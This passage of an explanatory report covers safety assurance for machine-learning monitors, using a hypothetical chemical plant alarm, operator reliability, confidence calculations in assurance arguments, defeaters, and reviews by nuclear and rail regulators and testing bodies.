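With the first machine, the pair misses almost seven times as many cases as the product of their average miss rates suggests. The third machine alone misses nearly twice as many cases as the first, but the pair misses less than a fifth as many when using it. A buyer who compared only the machines' average miss rates would therefore choose the wrong machine.

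Positive covariance is more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to AI models that write and test software, explains that if one underlying difficulty makes both parties more likely to fail, the covariance can't be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when one party finds everything equally difficult. The paper measures the effect with a ratio that equals 1 when failures are independent. Here, that ratio is the actual joint miss rate divided by the product of the two separate miss rates, which is 6.8 for the first machine in the table and 0.28 for the second.

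A learned detector can share people's weaknesses because people usually label its training data. If annotators overlook faint defects, the detector may learn to ignore them too. At the plant, the operator and the monitor rely on the same instruments, so a sensor fault could cause both to make mistakes. An operator who goes to the pump and listens to it gets information that the monitor doesn't have.

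The covariance formula also requires the person to look without the machine's influence. Strigini and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably, even when the instructions tell doctors to read the image first, so they offer a second model that separates the cases where the machine succeeds from those where it fails. Its figures are illustrative but, they say, realistic in size.

| Cancers | Share of cases | Software misses | Doctor misses when the software succeeds | Doctor misses when the software fails |
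|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the doctor and the software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would lower the total only to 18.7%, because doctors do nearly as well on those cancers without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the total to 17.1%. Even if the software missed no cancers, the total would still be 16.6%, because doctors sometimes see the marked area and decide it is harmless. These calculations assume that doctors behave the same way after the software improves, but doctors might become less careful.

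The formula for the plant's alarm path is a special case of this model, in which the operator never notices a cooling failure without an alarm. If the operator notices half of the failures the monitor misses and h is 1%, the alarm path fails on 1.25% of demands instead of 1.5%, which still isn't good enough. Watching the instruments can only make up for the monitor's misses, and at this plant most failures of the alarm path would happen after a genuine alarm.

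### Noticing that the monitor is wrong

The operator can make up for a miss only if somebody realises that the monitor is wrong. Adelard divides this into steps, from a vague concern to a permanent correction. At the plant, an operator might notice that the pump sounds rough although there is no alarm, and tell the shift supervisor. They check the instruments and establish that the cooling really is failing, so the monitor is wrong. They then reduce the load on the process to control the situation. Engineers can find the cause later and correct the monitor.

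Only the steps up to control have to happen within minutes. The owner should still assign every step, because an operator who reports a suspicion may have no authority to reduce the load.

Starting a check is the hardest part, because a monitor that misses a cooling failure looks the same as one watching a healthy plant. Adelard says that operators need to challenge the system whenever they are uncertain, even if the check finds nothing wrong. The plant's managers would have to accept some checks that find nothing, because operators will stop reporting their suspicions if managers criticise them for false ones.

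Explanations might help operators judge an alarm, but little evidence supports relying on them. In Adelard's view, current AI can't meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output, although simple models such as decision trees are easier to follow. Bye distinguishes explaining the machine's inner workings, which is probably impossible, from explaining the reasons for its conclusion, which may be possible. Seeing which readings had changed and when would probably be enough for the plant's operator.

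Such a display takes time to read, and it could mislead. If it highlights the pump when the valve has stuck, the operator may spend several of the ten minutes on the wrong equipment. The owner should test operators with and without the explanation, and include some runs with a wrong explanation. A higher success rate only on the runs where the explanation is right would be weak evidence that it makes the plant safer.

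### Time and practice

A person who hasn't been following the process needs time to understand it before taking over. An operator at the plant has ten minutes to do this, which is too long for a train. At 100 km/h, a train covers 278 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 390 metres to stop. If a remote operator took ten seconds to look at the camera image and decide, the detector would have to spot obstacles almost 670 metres away. Obstacle detection on a driverless train therefore has to trigger the brakes directly, even though false alarms then cause unnecessary braking.

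Even when operators have time to respond, automation can gradually make them less able to do so. Bye asks whether operators who only monitor a process can still intervene after a long period of inactivity, and whether people who have never run it by hand will ever acquire the skill. The questions are open, but the plant's owner has reason to worry about them. Operators used to look for the early signs of cooling failure themselves, but with the monitor in place they may practise this only when they respond to an alarm, and nearly all the alarms are false.

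Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI assistant could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be dangerous for a safety alarm, because an operator who expects deliberate errors may ignore a real warning. Simulator drills are safer. A crew that practised a cooling failure once a month would deal with about 60 simulated failures for every real one.

The drills should include cooling failures that the monitor doesn't report. Adelard says that operators must be able to do the AI's task themselves, or with conventional tools, before they can take responsibility for its output. They also need to understand its limitations and the data behind it. The owner can check for skill loss by measuring how quickly operators find a fault without the monitor, first before installation as a baseline and then every year.

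### Evidence for the assurance case

The owner has to support several separate claims about the operators.

| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have enough time | Task analysis, with times measured in a simulator | Whether the times include slow operators and any delay before the alarm |
| They fail on no more than a stated share of genuine alarms | Human reliability analysis with upper and lower limits; simulator results | Whether the plant can justify each favourable rating |
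| False alarms haven't made them ignore the monitor | Alarm logs and response times from real operation | Whether operators investigated each alarm or only silenced it |
| They can still find a fault without the monitor | Drills with the monitor switched off | Whether there are results from before installation |
| A second look by a person reduces misses | Results from the person and the machine on the same cases | Whether anyone simply multiplied the average miss rates |

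Much of this evidence is available only at certain stages of development. Stroeve and colleagues use a nine-level human readiness scale, which rates how ready a design is for the people who will use it. Designers test parts of the task at level 4, test prototypes in partial simulations at level 5 and move to a realistic simulator or the real workplace at level 6. At level 7, representative users test the full system where it will operate. Level 9 is normal use, with systematic checks on how people and technology perform together. Stroeve and colleagues recommend keeping progress on this scale in step with progress on the matching scale for technology. If a plant finished the monitor before testing the alarm display, its staff could discover too late that operators need more than ten minutes.

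Operators don't see the alarms during shadow running, so it can't show whether they will take them seriously. The owner therefore has to start with an estimate of h and check it in operation. HSE recommends monitoring alarm rates, response times, workload and the operators' own opinions of the alarms. Response times to false alarms are useful because there are about 53 false alarms a year and the operator doesn't know they are false when responding. If operators take longer and longer to investigate, h is probably rising.

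None of this is likely to support a claim of 0.4%. The owner could instead claim HSE's best figure of 1% and make the trip more reliable. If undetected breakdowns are the only reason the trip fails, testing it every eight months instead of every year would reduce its failures from 1 demand in 100 to 1 in 150, and the plant would just meet its safety target. With HSE's typical figure of 10%, the technicians would have to test the trip about once a month.

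## Putting the argument together and judging confidence in it

Each calculation so far covers one part of the plant's protection. The assurance case has to combine them into a single argument, and its readers then have to judge how likely some part of that argument is to be wrong.

### The complete case for the plant

Some figures have changed since the owner first divided up the safety target. Half of the permitted accident rate is now set aside for faults that the alarm path and the trip share, and the claimed failure rate for the operators is 1%, HSE's best figure. To make up for both, technicians test the trip every four months instead of once a year. In the tree below, each statement supports the one it is indented under. Its label shows whether it is a numerical claim, a judgement that needs evidence but has no number, or an assumption.

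- Cooling failures cause at most one accident in 10,000 years (number)
  - Risk budget: cooling begins to fail once a year on average (number)
  - The rate of cooling failures will not rise (assumption)
  - Shared faults disable both the alarm path and the trip on at most 1 demand in 20,000 (number)
  - Safeguards: the trip fails on at most 1 demand in 300 (number)
    - It breaks unnoticed about once in 50 years, and technicians test it every four months (number)
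    - Each test finds any breakdown (assumption)
  - The alarm path fails on at most 1.5% of demands (number)
    - The monitor misses at most 0.5% of demands (number)
      - Test bound: on demands like those in the test, it misses at most 0.2%, with 95% confidence, because it reported all 1,492 (number)
      - Engineers misjudged at most 0.1% of the test runs (number)
      - At most 0.2% of demands fall outside the operating domain, and all of these count as misses (number)
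      - Representativeness: the test has the same mix of conditions as the plant (judgement)
      - Simulated failures are as hard to recognise as real ones (assumption)
      - Documentation: the installed model is the one the engineers tested (judgement)
      - Nobody tuned the model on the test demands (judgement)
    - Operator response: operators fail to act in time on at most 1% of genuine alarms (number)
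      - An average operator needs eight of the ten minutes available (number)
      - Operators still take alarms seriously after about 53 false ones a year (judgement)
      - Operators respond to real failures as they do in drills (assumption)

The numbers combine as follows:

1 demand per year × (1/20,000 + 1.5% × 1/300) = 1/10,000 accidents per year

The plant only just meets its target, so an error in almost any of these numbers could invalidate the case. For example, if the plant has had 20 cooling failures in 20 years, the true demand rate could be as high as 1.54 a year, which would mean an accident about once every 6,500 years.

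Twelve of the 20 statements contain numbers, but only the 0.2% bound comes from a statistical test of the monitor. The 95% confidence applies only to that bound and can't be transferred to the top claim, which also depends on the simulator, the operators and the trip.

A tree like this can be complete in form and still lack a branch. One way to look for gaps is to start from a different set of top-level claims. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, do this for a hypothetical aircraft system that uses cameras and neural networks to steer along the runway after touchdown. Their report for the US Federal Aviation Administration bases the argument on three properties. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain them, intent means the specification captures what the system has to do, correctness means the implementation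 follows the specification, and innocuity means anything in the implementation that the requirements didn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

The plant's tree has no branch for innocuity. For example, if the monitor's software also copied every reading to an office network, someone would have to show that the copying couldn't delay an alarm.

### A numerical target and a duty to improve

Even a complete tree of this kind would show only that the plant meets a numerical target. Kläs, Adler and others at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, propose splitting the case for a learned component into two claims near the top. The first is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated confidence. The second is that the risk from its failures is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

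Their example is a driverless transport vehicle that has to recognise when a person is giving way to it. The first claim is that the vehicle wrongly detects a person giving way in no more than one in N cases, which the developers might have to show with 99.99% confidence. The second is that the developers have taken every measure that would make such mistakes rarer at reasonable cost.

The Fraunhofer group separates the two claims because a component can satisfy either one without the other. A traffic sign recogniser that gets 1 stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best anyone can reasonably build, yet still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A component can also meet its target while its developers ignore an easy improvement. The group thinks earlier arguments for learned components had problems because they mixed the two standards or didn't say which one they were using. For example, developers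 may report neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, but nobody knows how much coverage makes a detector safe enough. With two separate claims, neuron coverage supports only the ALARP claim, so it doesn't have to justify a failure rate.

The split also determines what each stage of development can contribute.

| Stage | Numerical target | ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes |
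| Building the model | No | Yes |
| Analysing and improving it | No | Yes |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | No |
| Operation | Yes | Yes |

Careful training can't excuse a failed test. While building the model, the developers have no fixed pass mark. They keep trying improvements, such as different training settings, until the benefit no longer justifies the effort. A team with poor data may reach that point early, because changing the settings won't teach a model about faults missing from its examples. The group accepts that too little is known about how well such measures work, and suggests collecting data in operation to find out.

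At the plant, the ALARP claim would need its own branch listing the improvements the owner considered, such as testing the trip every month. Over 20 years, monthly testing would prevent about 0.00075 accidents, which is worth roughly £37,000 if an accident does £50 million of harm. If the 180 extra tests cost £100 each, the owner would have to carry them out, even though the plant already meets its target.

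### What doubt does to the number

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the monitor misses no more than 0.5% of demands. The accident calculation needs a single miss rate, and 0.5% would be too low because it leaves out the 5% chance that the true rate is higher. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that assessing a risk requires both a claim and a numerical confidence in it.

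Engineers have sometimes avoided this problem informally. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an argument from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Experts were reasonably confident that the station's protection software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so it seemed cautious to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

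Let y be the claimed probability of failure and x the probability that the claim is wrong. In the worst case, a system that meets the claim fails with probability exactly y, and one that doesn't meet it fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the monitor, the claimed miss rate y is 0.005 and the doubt x is 0.05, so the result is 0.05475, or about 5.5%. That is eleven times the claimed miss rate, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Lowering y hardly helps, because the result can never be smaller than x. The experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

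With a miss rate of 5.5%, the plant would have an accident about once in 3,800 years instead of once in 10,000. The increase in accident frequency is limited because the trip still works on almost every demand, whatever is wrong with the monitor.

The 5% in this formula is the assessor's own doubt about the whole claim, including doubt about the simulator and the engineers' judgements, so the assessor can't take it from a test's 95% confidence level.

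### Relaxing the worst case

The formula assumes that the assessor can say nothing about the monitor beyond x and y. In practice there is usually some reason to believe that even a disappointing monitor would catch some faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that can use this knowledge, in which R is the overall risk:

R = P(argument correct) × R(if correct) + P(argument wrong) × R(if wrong)

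If the argument has a 95% chance of being right, and the monitor would miss 0.5% of demands when the argument is right and 10% when it is wrong, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or just under 1%. The owner would need separate evidence for the 10% figure.

Bishop and colleagues relax the assumption by adding demands that the system handled without failure. A single success rules out a system that always fails, and further successes make very high failure rates unlikely. Their method gives the following worst cases for the monitor.

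| Further demands without a miss | Miss rate to use in the calculation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.68% |
| 40 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0.52% |

So the penalty for doubt can look severe but be easy to remove. This works only if the assessor has not already counted these demands in reaching the 95%. If the doubt is about the simulator, another 100 simulated failures won't reduce it, but the 40 real failures recorded at similar plants would, provided the assessor had not used them to reach the 95%.

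As in the conservative Bayesian calculations for self-driving cars, the failure probability never falls below the claimed rate, here 0.5%, however many successes follow. An assessor can go below that rate by giving some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider a claim of 1 failure in 2,000 demands, held with 95% confidence. After 1,000 successes, the failure probability to use is 0.052%. If the assessor also thinks it 50% likely that the system has no faults, the probability drops to 0.019%. They think experts could reasonably hold such a belief about a simple, formally verified system. The plant's trip logic might qualify, but the learned monitor would not.

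The result also applies only to the next demand. If the owner used the 5.5% to calculate the chance that the monitor catches all of the next 20 cooling failures, they would get 32%. The correct worst-case figure is 86%, because in the worst case the monitor is either nearly always right or always wrong.

Bishop and colleagues report that IEC 61508 doesn't specify how confident anyone must be in the failure rates it sets. A British study group on nuclear software discussed adding a second principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", to ALARP, but nobody had adopted it by 2011.

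### Combining confidence across the argument

The plant's tree has 15 statements with nothing beneath them. If all of them must be true and their errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is the product of their 15 probabilities. The owner would need about 99.7% confidence in each statement to have 95% confidence in the top claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in a case arguing that an AI model couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. A fragment of the case with only seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially for judgements about the future.

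Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, respond that multiplying is often the wrong calculation. They recommended it in earlier work, but now choose a formula based on why a claim has several supporting claims. The table applies their formulas to three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
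|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their errors may be linked in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and their errors are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others cover | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

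The same three inputs can therefore give almost any answer above 55%, so a reviewer should check the choice of formula before the inputs. Most of the plant's argument belongs in the first two rows, because a good test result is useful only if the installed model is the one that was tested and the test was realistic.

The average in the third row can overstate confidence in a plant's safety, because a plant is safe only if all its hazards are under control. If ten hazards each have a claim held with 95% confidence, the average is also 95%. But if the errors in those claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%.

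When claims depend on one another in more complicated ways, analysts can use a Bayesian network. Littlewood and Wright use one in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* to study a claim with two separate lines of support. Bloomfield and Rushby give a smaller example, in which the specification for some software may be wrong. Both the software and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test has passed, are based on that specification, so a mistake in it can make both wrong. In their network, faulty software would pass its tests 33% of the time. Checking beforehand that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%.

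The probabilities they print give about 14%, not 33%. The result would be 33% only if a faulty oracle passed faulty software 86% of the time, but they put that figure at 30%. They say they made up the inputs, so the mistake doesn't undermine their example. In a real assurance case, a reader who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Dempster-Shafer theory is designed to show how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence. Suppose a reviewer assigns 60% support to the view that the plant's simulator is realistic, assigns 10% to the view that it isn't, and leaves 30% uncommitted. The belief that it is realistic is 60%, and the plausibility, which is everything not committed against it, is 90%. Methods that use a beta distribution make a similar distinction with a curve over the values from 0 to 1, which is wide when there is little evidence and narrows as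 evidence accumulates. CUBICS treats its test results in much the same way.

Both approaches work well for describing evidence about a single claim. Combining claims is harder, because researchers have proposed many rules for it and have not agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that these methods are meant to check the argument's logic, weigh objections to it and measure its strength in one calculation.

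### Implausible answers and the replies

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Researchers had usually supported the technique they proposed with one worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then varied it to see whether the answer stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically at all.

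In one of their examples, the claim that a system is safe depends on the list of its hazards being complete. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, a claim has 20 supporting claims, 19 strong and one very weak, and the strong ones hide the weak one. How an author divides the argument can also change the calculated confidence. Two supporting claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

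Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may go into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because reviewers first decide whether each claim is true and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Nobody would accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence, so reviewers would stop before the calculation. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the list, which would bring the answer down to 0.009%. They call the example of splitting a claim into ten contrived, because a tenth of the evidence would justify less than 95% confidence in each part.

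The reply works better for extreme cases than for moderate ones. Suppose 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 70%. The average is still 97.6%, and whether the weak claim counts as "true" depends on the reviewer, since the method sets no threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer no experiment showing that people who use their formulas make better decisions. They acknowledge that few practitioners in surveys and interviews have been enthusiastic about quantified confidence, and that some doubt whether a subtle judgement can be "reduced to a number".

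Words can mislead as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. For the plant, numbers are most useful for finding the statements that matter most. If lowering confidence in the simulator from 99% to 80% changes the decision, the owner should put more effort into the simulator.

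### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method in which the people building an assurance case record defeaters in it, along with what they did about each. Confidence then depends on how many serious objections the argument has withstood.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of defeater that GSN diagrams can include, and the plant's case could face both. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the support for a claim, even though the claim may still be true.

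| Defeater | Kind | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| In the last drill, two crews took 14 minutes | Rebuts the claim that operators act in time | A simpler response, followed by new drills |
| The simulator leaves out sensor noise that real failures have | Undercuts the test bound | Tests with recorded noise, or a claim that uses only real failures |
| Operators sometimes close the wrong valve while investigating a false alarm | Rebuts the claim of one cooling failure a year | Alarm logs, or a rule against touching the valves before a second check |

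The last defeater shows another gap in the tree, which includes false alarms only as a possible cause of operator carelessness. If 1 false alarm in 50 led to a new cooling failure, the demand rate would roughly double, and so would the accident rate.

In Assurance 2.0, authors must answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. They may accept a doubt only if its risk is below a set threshold. They must also consider how these doubts add up, which prevents them from dismissing a long list of problems one at a time. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

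Defeaters suit the plant's judgements and assumptions better than probabilities do, because engineers can investigate a specific doubt such as "the simulator leaves out sensor noise" but can't tell what to investigate from "80% confidence in the simulator". However, the number of defeaters also depends on how hard people looked, so a short list may come from a good system or from a lazy review.

Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the developer to search for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest ranking defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. At the plant, the owner might start with the valve problem, because the alarm logs already exist and the effect on the accident rate could be large.

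Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models to estimate how likely claims and defeaters are to be true. The models act as the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. The researchers value the method because other people can repeat it and read the reasoning, which makes the estimates easier to check. But agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes, just as an operator and a monitor may overlook the same fault.

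### Do assurance cases work?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, which came from fuel reaching a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the case between 2001 and 2005 but left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

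Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this belief, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong, but a new name would be easy to ignore. Requiring authors to record defeaters changes their task more, although a team that only wanted approval could still list only objections it knew how to answer.

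The inquiry shows that a safety case can fail badly, but one accident can't show how often this happens, or how many accidents other safety cases have prevented. Answering those questions would take controlled comparisons, for instance between reviewers given a structured argument and reviewers given the same evidence without one. Several experiments and surveys have collected opinions on the methods for evaluating assurance cases. These opinions are useful for designing tools, but they don't show whether reviewers catch more of the dangerous mistakes.

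Assurance cases are hard to review partly because of the volume of material. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. They warn that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may check its presentation instead of its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they gave assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and sometimes gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the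 reviews.

Newer models would probably write better reviews, but the experiment measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and a review can do well on all three and still miss a mistake that would cause an accident. Planting known errors in a case would directly test how many reviewers, human or model, catch such mistakes. For example, someone could change the trip's test interval in the maintenance plan from four months to a year and leave the rest of the plant's case unchanged. Every page would still look reasonable, but the accident rate would be twice the permitted rate.

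## Independent review and changes after approval

The plant's owner wrote the assurance case and wants to use the monitor, so someone with no stake in whether it is used has to check the case. The check covers only the plant and the model as they were at the time. Pumps wear, technicians replace sensors and developers retrain models, and after each change someone has to work out how much of the evidence still holds.

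### What an assessor does

An assessor of the plant's case would receive the argument, the supporting records, access to the monitor and the owner's plan for handling changes. The assessor can check whether the top claim follows from the statements below it by reading the argument, but has to visit the plant and repeat some of the work to check whether those statements are true. For example, the assessor might rerun some of the 1,492 test demands on the control-room computer, watch an unannounced drill, or compare the trip's maintenance log with the promised four-month interval.

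Spot checks can't confirm every number. For example, the owner claims that engineers misjudged at most 0.1% of the 1,492 test runs, which means no more than one run. If they had misjudged two, the assessor would have to re-examine about 1,160 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. A smaller sample can still reveal careless work, which would be a reason to distrust the rest.

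The assessor, or the regulator the assessor advises, can then accept the case, refuse it, ask for more evidence or accept it with conditions. A useful condition limits the harm if a particular doubt turns out to be justified.

| Doubt about the plant's case | Possible condition | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the false alarm rate in real operation | Six months of shadow running | Alarm logs from that period |
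| Few test demands occurred during start-up | A second operator watches the instruments during start-up | More tests of start-up failures |
| Simulated failures may be too easy to recognise | Technicians test the trip every three weeks | Enough real failures that the monitor reported |
| The supplier may change the model | The owner installs no new version without a fresh review | Nothing, because this doubt is permanent |

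### Weld inspection and waste sorting

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies examine a possible application together before anyone asks for permission to use it. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes one that ONR led from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the regulator for defence nuclear sites. Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought applications they were considering. The participants discussed mock assurance cases built on three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them.

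One application was the inspection of welds, where a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. Radiographers currently look for defects in radiographs, images similar to medical X-rays. In the proposed system, one AI component would find defects and another would decide which need action. A qualified radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but check the cleared images only periodically.

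The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence. A test of 29 defects with no misses would be enough to show this. But a defect reaches the radiographer only if both components handle it correctly. If each component independently succeeded on 90% of actionable defects, the radiographer would see only 81% of them.

The radiographer's review corrects false alarms much better than misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show an actionable defect and the AI clears 10 of those by mistake. A radiographer who checks a random 5% of the cleared images, and recognises every defect in them, has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Periodic checks are more useful for noticing that the AI has become much worse. If it cleared 50 of the 100 defective images, the same check would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

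The developers also trained and tested the models only on images with defects. Their test therefore can't show directly how often the system would flag a sound weld, although most welds are sound.

In the waste-sorting application, AI would visually identify particular items to help separate intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste. The present method, careful human inspection combined with gamma measurements, has put no items in the wrong category. The companies want to keep that record while sorting faster. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the ones it has identified. This check would catch items the AI identified wrongly, but not those it missed, unless the gamma detector also scanned everything else.

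ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to the operator, so few technologies would be incompatible with it. In some of the applications, other steps in the work also partly compensated for possible AI failures. The finding therefore doesn't transfer to a monitor that safety depends on more heavily.

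ONR says that its report on the sandbox trial is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application for approval. This separation matters because the sandbox was meant to speed up the use of AI, and regulators who helped develop an idea may find it harder to reject.

The discussions also showed that before an operator can submit a case, it needs staff who can judge a contractor's evidence, because the operator stays legally responsible even if the contractor supplies the AI. ONR reports that these skills are scarce in the nuclear sector. The operator also needs access to the evidence, but suppliers may refuse to share training data or performance figures that they regard as their property. An operator that asks for these only after buying the system may have nothing to show the assessor.

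According to ONR, research for the regulator hasn't yet found suitable ways to assure AI systems whose failure would have serious consequences, although there are signs that a suitable design of the wider system could make some of them acceptable. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) says that AI standards are still too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. It recommends trying assessment methods on systems with limited or no control before moving to fully autonomous ones.

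### Anomaly detection in nuclear plants

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a similar exercise on a system much more like the plant's monitor. In the first cycle of its RegLab project, participants considered a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, plant operators and technology developers wrote a mock case covering safety, security and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops. Regulators or research bodies in Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the project.

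In OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough for applications with high safety implications, but they still wanted AI systems to justify their outputs in a way that others can measure and audit. Explanations can't replace other safeguards at the chemical plant either, because when the monitor misses a cooling failure, it raises no alarm to explain.

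For high-stakes decisions, the participants wanted several different barriers. A physical model or a set of fixed rules could confirm the AI's output, or the AI could only supplement a conventional analysis. They also wanted independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the system within the conditions its training covered.

A plant owner might use an AI monitor to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, which could use up the monitor's safety benefit. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant relied on the monitor to run with less spare cooling, and cooling failures rose from one a year to two. The accident rate would double, even though the monitor worked as well as before.

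These findings are experienced people's judgements about an imaginary system, so they are weak evidence of how well a real detector would perform. The participants recommended setting up working groups to write guidance on testing AI and on the limits of its use. Until that guidance exists, an assessor has few agreed criteria to apply.

### The safe.trAIn assessment

The assessors in the safe.trAIn project had more to review, because the project had built an obstacle detector and written an example safety case. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025) describes the work of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Its staff first derived requirements for the safety case from existing standards. During development they checked whether the project's methods were suitable for meeting those requirements, and at the end they assessed the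 case. A shortage of test data delayed the case, so the assessment started late and the project ran three months longer than planned.

In the summary of the same report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the detector performed too poorly in tests to be used as intended. The safety case relied heavily on tests, which could represent real operation only to a limited extent. There was also too little evidence that some of the tools for testing the AI worked properly.

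A second testing company, TÜV NORD, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the detector didn't achieve the required range of 600 metres, and that the proof of its safety was less mature than for conventional software. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle but wants the developers to carry it out more thoroughly, especially when proving that their measures are as effective as they claim. It also warns that a fault in a training tool can cause errors in the model that are hard to find, because the tool produces the model's behaviour from examples.

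The assessors were able to reject a detector despite an extensive safety case, which is a good sign for the method, but this doesn't show that they could recognise a detector that was good enough. Both companies were also partners in the project, and TÜV Rheinland led the work on the requirements. That is reasonable in research, but an assessor who helped write the requirements may be less likely to notice that one is missing.

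The assessors had few fixed rules to apply. Röhrig explains that because EN 50716, the railway software standard, advises against AI, a developer who uses it anyway has to justify it for the particular application and prove that each measure is effective. TÜV NORD therefore expects assessments of learned systems to rely less on checking conformity with rules and more on individual expert judgement, so a developer should agree on the criteria with the assessor before testing starts.

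### The search for an approved example

None of these exercises led to approval of a monitor for use, and approved safety functions that rely on machine learning are hard to find. ONR knows of only limited use of AI in operating nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions. Röhrig knew of no system that fully takes over obstacle detection from a train driver.

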